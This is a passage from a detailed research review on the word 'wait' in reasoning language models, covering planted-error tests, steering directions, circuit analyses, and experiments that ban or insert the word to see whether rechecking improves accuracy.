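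The models also learned different things from their seed traces. Claude's Countdown traces contained failed attempts followed by new ones, and removing the backtracking would have meant rewriting the solution, so Llama had copied something it could use to find an answer. In the traces that Kou and colleagues used, "wait" only opened sentences, and deleting it still left a complete solution. The Qwen model may therefore have copied little more than a way to begin sentences.

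The two studies also counted different things. One used GPT-4o-mini to identify backtracking in any wording, while Kou and colleagues counted the word "wait". In the original Countdown run, Qwen first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of verbal checks would have fallen even though the model was still searching. The transplanted "wait" could have disappeared in the same way, with any useful rechecking left in place, but the word's disappearance alone isn't enough to establish whether that happened.

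Other differences weaken the comparison further. Llama was bad at Countdown and had no good alternative to the new behaviour, whereas Qwen2.5-Math could already solve many of its problems without "wait". Gandhi and colleagues used PPO with a small KL penalty, while Kou and colleagues used GRPO. A fairer test would fine-tune two copies of the same model on real backtracking traces for Countdown, one on traces with "Wait," at each change of direction and the other on the same traces with the word deleted. If both copies kept backtracking after reinforcement learning but the first stopped writing "Wait,", we would know that the reward had favoured backtracking and not the word.

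Olmo 3's "wait" pattern started from a better position than the transplanted one. The base model had seen billions of tokens of reasoning traces, and by the end of mid-training its use of the word was already somewhat connected to mistakes.

### Does "wait" become a better sign of a mistake?

That connection shows up in the planted-error test, which Kou and colleagues ran before and after Olmo 3's zero-RL training. The first two rows of the table show how often "wait" appeared within two sentences.

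| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after a planted mistake (H) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a correct step (F) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| z(H) | −0.07 | 0.63 |
| z(F) | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] | 0.46 | 0.01 |

After training, the model was better at writing "wait" after mistakes and not after correct steps. It was also more likely to write the word in general, as its initial bias towards continuing without comment had almost disappeared.

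If the model had only come to write "wait" more readily, with d′ still at 0.77, its hit rate would have been about 54% at a false-alarm rate of 25.4%. The actual hit rate was 73.7%. By this estimate, about 7 points of the 27-point rise in hits come from writing "wait" more readily, and the other 19 or so from better distinguishing mistakes from correct steps.

Even so, "wait" is only a modest clue that something has gone wrong, because correct steps are much more common than mistakes. If one step in ten contained a mistake, about 21% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong for the base model and 24% for the trained one.

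Kou and colleagues had predicted that "wait" would lose its connection with mistakes, with false alarms rising and sensitivity (d′) staying flat. Instead, d′ rose. This also counts against the "ritual" account, in which reinforcement learning spreads a word that does nothing, and fits the "honest report" account better. But part of the rise may come from the model getting better at mathematics. A model that solves 85% of problems will probably notice more wrong sums than one that solves 52%, even if its habit of writing "wait" hasn't otherwise changed.

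The test also leaves much of the growth in "wait" unexplained. The word's overall rate rose about two and a half times, but it became only slightly more common after the correct steps in the test, so most of the extra uses must come in places the test doesn't cover. These include after the model's own mistakes, later in the solution and in repeated checks of a finished answer. Some of these uses could be useful, but others, like "Wait, 2 is 2/1," probably aren't.

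Reinforcement learning changed the results much less in the Think models, which had already been fine-tuned, than in the zero-RL run. When "wait" is counted together with "hmm", "actually" and similar markers, sensitivity to planted mistakes (d′) went from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B Think model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B one, while it rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in the zero-RL run. Before their reinforcement learning began, both Think models were better than the Olmo 3 base model at marking planted mistakes, so earlier training had already taught them some of what the zero-RL model learned through reward.

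## Is the internal machinery for backtracking already in the base model?

Much of the machinery for backtracking is already in the base models whose internals researchers have examined. These models seem to lack whatever triggers it at the right moment.

The planted-error test gave a hint that the base model already has some of this machinery. The Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" more than twice as often after mistakes as after correct steps, so something inside it must have responded to the mistakes. Researchers can't tell from the output alone whether a model that carries on without comment has also registered a mistake, so they have to look at the numbers it computes while it reads and writes.

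### Hidden states, directions and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which carries what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

A direction is another list of the same length. To find one linked to backtracking, researchers often average the hidden states at points where a trace is about to backtrack and subtract the average over all the traces:

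v = mean state before backtracking − mean state overall

Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), because the first number is 2 higher on average before a backtrack and the second is the same on average.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model writes:

new state = old state + α × v

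Here α sets the strength. If the model then backtracks more often, the direction affects backtracking and doesn't merely accompany it.

### A direction that works only after fine-tuning

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. The fine-tuned model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. The researchers then recorded the base model's hidden states at layer 10 as it processed the same text. They used tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

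Adding the resulting direction to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but the direction had no such effect on the base model it came from. A direction computed from the fine-tuned model's own hidden states also raised the frequency of these words in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. Some similarity is expected, since both came from the same positions in the same text and one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The base model's direction also worked about as well as the fine-tuned model's own, which is more informative than the similarity.

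The direction doesn't simply represent the word "wait". When Ward and colleagues applied the model's final step, which turns hidden states into word scores, to the direction itself, the scores didn't noticeably favour "wait" or "but". They still don't know what the direction represents. In a post about the work, they say they looked into whether it might be something like uncertainty, without a clear result. The direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, and sometimes inactive where backtracking does follow, so it can be only part of the trigger.

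The failure in the base model is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the researchers measured it by counting "wait" and "hmm". They checked this count against GPT-4o's labels, but only on text from the fine-tuned model. A base model that wrote "let's try another way" when steered would have scored zero. Even in the fine-tuned model, the count became less reliable as steering got stronger. Without steering, GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences containing these words as backtracking, but only 48% at the highest strength they checked.

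A base model can carry a signal for backtracking even though it seldom backtracks in its own solutions. It is trained to predict text, and tracking signs that a writer is about to have second thoughts helps it predict forum posts. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before OpenAI published o1's traces, so the model's signal didn't come from those traces.

### Steering Qwen2.5

*From Emergence to Control* found that Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own reflects in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500. The researchers also took traces from a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output and cut them off just before a "wait". When Qwen2.5-1.5B continued these traces, it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

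The base model may have responded to a doubtful step at the end of the trace. It may also have responded to the trace's style, since text that begins "Okay, so I need to" is more likely to contain second thoughts anywhere. A test that could separate the two explanations is to cut the same traces at points where no "wait" followed and count how often the base model reflects there.

The researchers did make this kind of comparison for hidden states, between full stops and similar tokens just before a "wait" and the same tokens elsewhere. On a two-dimensional map of the states at layer 15, the two groups separated clearly in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Such maps can exaggerate the separation, so a classifier tested on new problems would be stronger evidence.

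They then steered with a slightly different formula:

new state = old state + α × v × (old state · v)

The dot product measures how far the state already points along the direction. If v has length 1 and α is 0.5, a component of 2 becomes 3 and a component of −2 becomes −3. This steering therefore amplifies the state's existing component, whether positive or negative, whereas Ward and colleagues added the same vector to every state.

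Steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8%, while its answers doubled in length to about 2,700 tokens. Forcing the model to continue after an added "wait" raised accuracy to only 46.0%. On a set of difficult science questions, steering lowered accuracy slightly, from 16.2% to 14.8%.

The 12-point gain started from a low baseline of 44.8%. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) measured 63.9% for the same base model without steering. Some of the gain could therefore come from getting the model to write a full solution, which a better prompt can also do, rather than from reflection the base model was already capable of. The main results report accuracy and length for the steered base models, but not how often they reflected.

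### Learning how and learning when

A direction gives a model a push but doesn't settle when the push should come. Venhoff and colleagues studied the two separately by building a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it:

1. They used the reasoning model's hidden states to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or checking a result.
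2. For each kind, they trained a direction in the base model that made its next token more like the reasoning model's.
3. The base model then wrote solutions while the reasoning model read along. Where both predicted the same next token, the base model wrote it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's hidden state selected one of the kinds, and the program steered the base model in that direction.

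They scored each hybrid by how much of the accuracy gap it closed:

gap closed = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on MATH-500, that is (81.8 − 61.1) / (95.8 − 61.1), or about 60%. These are results on MATH-500 for seven of the nine pairs:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
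| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
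| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four zero-RL models while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For models fine-tuned on traces, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids closed an average of 11% of the gap. That average matches their results table only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

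In one example, Qwen2.5-32B has to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. It gives a wrong answer without steering, but the steered hybrid makes a first estimate, rejects it as too low, tries specific values and reaches the correct answer, 17. The base model could evidently revise an estimate if something else determined when to do so.

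It is harder to say how much else the reasoning model supplied. It processed every token and influenced where the steering happened, which direction the program used and how strong the push was. The small number of interventions doesn't by itself rule out that some of the reasoning model's mathematics reached the base model this way. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't carry enough information to give away the answers, but 60 steered tokens with a choice of 15 directions at each could carry more than 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10.

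Their control experiments are better evidence, because they show that both the choice of steering direction and its timing mattered. For the 1.5B and 32B zero-RL pairs, the full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. When the kind of reasoning was picked at random at each point, it closed only 20% to 28%. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the 32B pair and made the 1.5B hybrid worse than its base model.

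This success is weak evidence about "wait", though, because Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B hardly ever writes it. The method did worst on models that do write it. One category of sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model from the Ward experiment, was "Self-Checking", and its top example was "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" The hybrid for this model closed essentially none of the gap, much as steering had failed to make the same base model write "wait".

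One possible reason is that Llama-3.1-8B has no usable way of checking itself until fine-tuning supplies one. Another is that the hybrid had to close a 62-point gap, much of which may reflect mathematics that the student learned from R1. Venhoff and colleagues also accept that their training may have missed better directions.

### What happens just before the word?

In models that do write "wait", the change of course begins before the word appears. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced it through the 28 layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 535 points where the model wrote "Wait". The researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, words such as "but" and "so" were among the highest-scoring. "Wait" began to rise only in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Asking for a concise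 answer shifted the balance from "but" towards "so" and made "wait" less likely.

All of that happens while the model computes a single token. A model can also show faint signs of backtracking one step ahead. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* reports that classifiers that use hidden states predict backtracking better than those that use the text. At best, the hidden-state classifiers caught 47% of backtracks while wrongly flagging 5% of other steps. If one step in twenty were a backtrack, only about a third of the flagged steps would be correct.

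In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) asked which of these internal signals a fine-tuned model shares with its base. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the hidden states of two related models into a shared list of features. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distillation, then picked, from 32,768 features, the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it.

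Many of the features that raise or lower the probability of "wait" were present in both the base model and the fine-tuned model, which fits the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing features. Others appeared only in the fine-tuned model, and more of these lowered the probability than raised it. Fine-tuning on traces therefore seems to teach a model when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it. Troitskii and colleagues warn that the method sometimes misclassifies features.

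They also steered the fine-tuned model with each feature as it looked for three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening some of the features that promote "wait" produced strings of "wait wait wait". Strengthening a feature that suppresses the word led the model to write that it should return to its initial approach. So the internal signals for the word and for going back can be separate, although the test used a single prompt and some of the steered text barely made sense.

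#### A circuit in four parts

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It reports that a change of course is determined inside the model before it writes a word like "wait". Removing the internal signal behind the change made models backtrack about half as often, but they got just as many answers right. This held across several model families, in mathematics and other subjects.

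The title overstates this result. Half of the backtracking remained, and it may have included the cases that corrected mistakes. If a model backtracks ten times in a solution and only one of those corrects a mistake, removing five of the other nine would leave its answer unchanged.

In one model, the researchers mapped the whole circuit and looked for each part in the base model:

| Part | What it does | In the base model? |
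|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Provides one of the two signals that can lead to a pivot | Yes |
| Evaluator | Tracks whether the reasoning so far is correct | Yes |
| Gate | Combines the two signals | No, reinforcement learning adds it |
| Actuator | Produces the word that announces the change | Yes |

On this account, a base model can detect errors in its reasoning and can write "wait", but it lacks a mechanism for the first to trigger the second. The researchers couldn't reproduce that mechanism by steering the hidden states along one or a few directions. They had to change the states along many directions at once.

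This could explain why a single direction had no effect on the base Llama-3.1-8B but worked after fine-tuning, since the base model would have had no gate for the direction to act on. It also fits the success of the zero-RL hybrids, which used only a handful of directions. In those hybrids, the reasoning model determined when to apply the directions and so served as the gate.

Reinforcement learning can be credited with the gate only if no other training came between the two models. If developers had first fine-tuned the base model on reasoning traces, the traces could have produced the gate, and comparing the base and finished models would give the same result. The map also covers only one model, and the way the gate combines its signals varies by subject.

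### Does this apply to zero-RL?

Most of these experiments used models fine-tuned on R1's traces, even where the researchers describe the behaviour as a product of reinforcement learning. The experiments show what a base model contributes when it learns to imitate traces full of "wait", but not whether reinforcement learning alone would have found and connected the same parts.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a zero-RL model in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with R1-Zero's recipe until it tried one combination after another, labelling each "this works" or, when the target was 28, "not 28". They then looked for the parts of the model that did this checking.

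They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when an attempt was correct. Switching off three of these was enough to disable the check. The model would reach the right total, mark it as incorrect and keep searching.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the base model, with five worked examples in the prompt so that it would use the same format. Switching off all 33 heads again disrupted the checking almost every time, but switching off only the three heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

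This is the most direct evidence that zero-RL can build on machinery from the base model, but the task is unusually easy to check. The target is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers, whereas finding a false step in a proof would take more than a comparison. The examples in the prompt also told the base model when to check, so the test could show that it had the machinery but not whether it would have used it without those examples.

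The researchers ran a similar test on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had learned from traces. After they switched off many more of its heads, the model often labelled a correct sum as wrong and then recovered. In one case it wrote, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The researchers evidently hadn't disabled all of its ways of checking.

In theory, reinforcement learning could build the missing part from nothing. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* treats reasoning as finding a path through a maze of choices and proves that, in this setting, RLVR teaches backtracking to a base model that couldn't do it. Part of what the model learns is where the difficult choices are, which is again a matter of timing. The proof covers only a toy problem, so it doesn't show that this happened in R1-Zero.

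Learning when to backtrack may also be a bigger change than it sounds. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models a trace as a series of switches between internal modes, and reports that fine-tuning reorganises how models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters move between them. Transplanting the new pattern of switches into base models improved their results on hard problems. The base models could therefore use the pattern, but next-token training hadn't produced it.

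Olmo 3 would allow a more direct test, because its developers released checkpoints from before mid-training, after it and throughout zero-RL. Researchers could compute a backtracking direction at each checkpoint, use it to steer that checkpoint, and count how often the model revises its reasoning, whatever words it uses. If steering first worked after mid-training, the reasoning traces would be the likely source of the missing connection. If it first worked partway through zero-RL, the case for reinforcement learning would be much stronger.

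## Does writing "wait" help the model reach the right answer?

Adding "wait" can help a model that has just made a mistake. Most of the benefit seems to come from the rechecking that follows, which other words can also prompt. Many models do about as well on mathematics when researchers forbid the word.

Banning "wait" is also a weak test of where the habit came from. Accuracy should fall if reinforcement learning favoured the word because it was useful, and hold steady if the model only copied a style. But accuracy can hold steady even if the word was useful, because the model can write "hold on" instead or recheck a step without saying so, or because the word may have helped only early in training. Accuracy can also fall even if the model only copied a style, because training on reasoning traces full of "wait" gives it few examples of how to continue without the word.

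### Banning the word

The largest set of bans comes from Wang and colleagues, who chose their seventeen words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. The list goes well beyond hesitation. It includes "but", "however", "check", "verify" and "now". These are the results for three reasoning models whose training included reinforcement learning:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Length of responses |
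|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16% to 31% shorter |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23% to 28% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13% to 16% shorter |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so over five runs a change of two percentage points is three attempts out of 150. None of the AIME changes is clearly different from zero. The scoring may also have favored the ban, because it counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before the reasoning ended, and shorter responses are less likely to reach that limit.

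Skipping the reasoning altogether hurt accuracy far more. QwQ-32B's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 73.3% to 46.7% when a prompt told it to skip its reasoning, although the researchers also gave it a smaller token budget in that test.

The ban lowered scores more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's score fell about two points on three tests and 7.25 points on a fourth, where its responses became 60% shorter. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival way to shorten traces, argues that banning all these words can disrupt a model's reasoning.

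The ban also hurt distilled models more. Wang and colleagues repeated it on three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which they class as distilled. Their scores fell by more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 one, while Qwen3-32B's stayed about the same. Size could explain that difference, but a similar ban also hurt larger distilled models. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) banned nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillations of R1, and performance fell by around 10%.

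The ban hurt the models that had only copied "wait" more than those also trained on rewards, which is the reverse of what the simple test predicts. A likely reason is that a distilled model has learned to continue one particular kind of text, and the ban pushes it into text it has rarely seen. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at reaching answers from whatever it writes. The two groups aren't cleanly separated, though. QwQ-32B probably learned from traces before its reinforcement learning, and Kou and colleagues list Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as having had both kinds of training.

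In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned more than thirty words in two of R1's distilled models and found smaller losses and some gains. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on three of four tests, going from 21.6% to 23.4% on the 2024 AIME. But they limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which is very short for these models on competition problems. Kim and colleagues measured 50.0% for the same model on the same competition. Under this limit, anything that shortens a response may raise the score.

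When Yu and colleagues banned hesitation words, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. In a control experiment, they instead banned ordinary words that were about as common, such as "few", "number" and "total", and the score fell to 10.0%. This suggests that the first loss had little to do with hesitation, and that banning any set of common words may be enough to disrupt a small model.

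### What takes the word's place?

Models often still recheck their work when they are banned from writing "wait". In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model solving a word problem about apples instead writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the question and corrects its answer from 170 to 350. Kim and colleagues found "No, that's not quite right" in place of "Hmm", and "Another way to see this" in place of "Alternatively".

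On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues compared the ban with the softer method of instructing the model to use formal language and avoid the listed words. They used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each response contained self-reflection.

| 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K | Accuracy | Responses that had reflected before |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 91.2% | |
| Words banned | 89.5% | Almost all still reflected |
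| Instruction to avoid the words | 87.7% | Most stopped reflecting |

Accuracy fell further when the reflection disappeared along with the words. We can't attribute the whole difference to reflection, because an instruction to write formally can change many other things about a solution. On another test, MMLU-Pro, the instruction even made "wait" more common.

### Adding the word

Researchers can also add "wait" where a model would have stopped reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Whenever the resulting model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and inserted "Wait" instead, a method they call budget forcing. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". They add "Wait" before it answers, and it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

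Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains levelled off after "wait" had been added six times, and adding it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful for separating the word from the extra reasoning. The researchers blocked the end marker twice and added either a word or nothing:

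| What they added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops when it chooses | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without adding a word lowered two of the three scores, so adding a word seems to help it use the extra space. There is little evidence that the word has to be "Wait". "Hmm" did as well as "Wait" on two tests, and on the third "Wait" solved only one more problem out of 30.

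Later tests of budget forcing have been less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the models repeated their previous answer, and on some they switched back and forth between answers. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) rotated "Wait" with phrases such as "But hold on" to avoid loops. One model improved with up to six additions and dipped at eight, while another version of it got worse throughout.

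Muennighoff and colleagues wondered whether adding "Wait" would help more in a model trained with reinforcement learning, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still treats this as an open question. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports one discouraging result, from a model trained with RLVR under a fixed limit on response length. At the largest budget, adding "Wait" made the model write roughly 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per problem, but accuracy had already levelled off at much smaller budgets.

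#### When does a prompt to reconsider pay off?

The benefit of prompting a model to reconsider depends on how often it was right to begin with. If a is the model's accuracy, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and b the share of right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × b

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide the numbers for this. They had versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B answer MATH-500 problems, then ran each problem again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. That means the second pass repaired about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. It paid off because the model was wrong twice as often as it was right. If the same rates held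 for a stronger model, one that already solved more than half the problems would lose accuracy.

The cue also included an instruction to think step by step, which may explain part of the gain. On cryptic crosswords, the same cue added less than half a point.

Kim and colleagues took wrong solutions from the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B base models, cut them off partway and added a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The models then reached the right answer in around 15% of cases. When the researchers cut the solutions off at 90% of their length and added nothing, the models almost never did. The differences between phrases were small, though those with "Wait" did slightly better. Like Shah and colleagues, they didn't test correct solutions, so the results don't show how often an expression of doubt leads a model away from a right answer.

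### How often does rechecking change the answer?

Without intervention, reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have given one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, four trained with reinforcement learning and four distilled. A language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The paper counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

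More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can still matter for a strong model. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more errors. Some of the extra errors may come from the tool that detected the first answer, which could stop the model in the wrong place.

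Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the accuracy added by later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. In these runs, reinforcement learning did little to improve rechecking after the first answer. It could still have made that rechecking more common, because GRPO also reinforces a "wait" that only confirms a right answer.

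Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues cut traces off after one to six answers and fine-tuned two models on equal amounts of each. Training on traces with six answers instead of one raised accuracy by about four points, and nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers. Raising the share of training traces in which a reflection fixed a mistake, even from none to all, made no consistent difference. They suggest that reflective traces help by showing several ways to solve the same problem. A model could therefore gain from traces full of "wait" without getting better at correcting itself.

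These figures don't include backtracking before the first complete answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before a jump in the model's confidence in an answer from one that comes after it. The model is usually still working on the problem before the jump, and double-checking or summing up after it. The *First Try Matters* results mostly describe the "wait" that comes after the jump.

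Kim and colleagues counted corrections anywhere in a solution and found many more. Using GPT-5, they identified 755 traces in which Qwen3-8B left a wrong path and reached the right answer, compared with 22 for its base model. Most of these corrections followed a visible contradiction or failed check, but 179 followed an expression of doubt about a step with no clear sign of an error. In a separate sample from four reasoning models, only about a quarter of such unprompted doubts came when the solution had gone wrong.

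#### Changes of strategy during training

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked for a bigger event, a change of strategy partway through a trace, and followed it through GRPO training. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars to free one of them. GPT-4o labelled traces that contained both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of approach. It found one in 6.3% of traces.

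For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with such a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. That comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Comparing attempts at the same problem shrank the gap to about 8 points. The remaining gap may only mean that the model changes strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

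The result over time is more relevant to the pattern's origin. If training had taught the models to change strategy when it helped, shifts should have become more useful at later checkpoints, but they didn't. However, 950 steps of training raised this model's accuracy on mathematics by only four points, so it may not have learned enough for the change to show. The definition of a shift was also strict, and at most 5% of traces from DeepSeek-R1 met it, even though that model writes "wait" very often.

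### The case for writing doubt down

Kim and colleagues argue that these studies focus too much on particular words. In their view, a model benefits from "epistemic verbalization", or writing out its uncertainty about its own reasoning. A calculation can go wrong without ever producing a contradiction, and a written doubt can still lead the model to check its earlier steps.

They put the argument in terms of entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 0 bits if one answer is certain and 5 bits if 32 answers are equally likely. Let H₀ be the entropy at the start. They assume the following:

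- While the entropy is above some threshold, each written doubt lowers it by at least δ.
- At each token, the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ.

The expected drop per token is then at least ρδ. Since the total drop can't exceed H₀, the expected number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is at most

H₀ / (ρδ)

If the uncertainty starts at 5 bits, each doubt lowers it by 0.1 bits and there is one doubt in every hundred tokens, the limit is 5,000 tokens. The published version subtracts the threshold from H₀, which isn't quite right because the last drop can go past the threshold. The conclusion still holds that occasional doubt is enough to bring the uncertainty down, even if no error ever becomes visible.

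The weakest part of the proof is its first assumption, that written doubt helps, because that is the question in dispute. The proof also assumes that no other step makes the model less certain. Finally, low entropy doesn't show that an answer is correct, since a model that is certain of a wrong answer has zero entropy. Kim and colleagues are mainly concerned with solutions that go wrong without any sign of trouble.

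They say doubt must be written down because uncertainty inside the model can't otherwise affect what it writes next. This claim is also too strong. The model computes each next token from its hidden states, and *Backtracking is Decorative* found that a change of course is settled in those states before "wait" appears.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Besides banning and adding words, Kim and colleagues tried training models not to express doubt. They told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned it on 800 of its correct solutions. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation and from 50.0% to 30.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

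The true loss for the larger model may be much smaller. Before fine-tuning, it scored 80.0% at temperature 0.7 but only 50.0% at temperature 0. In a related experiment, the researchers tested their fine-tuned models at temperature 0. If they did the same here, the fair comparison is between 50.0% and 43.3%, a difference of two problems. A control model fine-tuned on 800 of its own ordinary solutions would also help interpret the result, because problems that a model can solve without doubt are probably easier than average.

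A further analysis of one AIME problem supports their view that the doubt matters more than the token. They tracked how closely the model's hidden states were related to the right answer. The relationship tended to strengthen where the model's output expressed doubt about its work, as in "Wait, let me check", but not at a "Hmm" that expressed no doubt.

### Is it the word or the rechecking?

Few of these experiments change the word and leave the rechecking alone. The table sorts the main ones by what happened to each.

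| Experiment | The word | The rechecking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in models with reinforcement learning (Wang) | Gone | Continues in a printed example | About the same on mathematics |
| Ban in distilled models (Wang, Kim) | Gone | Sometimes continues in other words | Falls, most on hard problems |
| "Hmm" added instead of "Wait" (Muennighoff) | Replaced | Prompted either way | Same on two of three tests |
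| Stopping at the first answer (Kang) | Not tested | Stops after that answer | Falls by 3.8 points |
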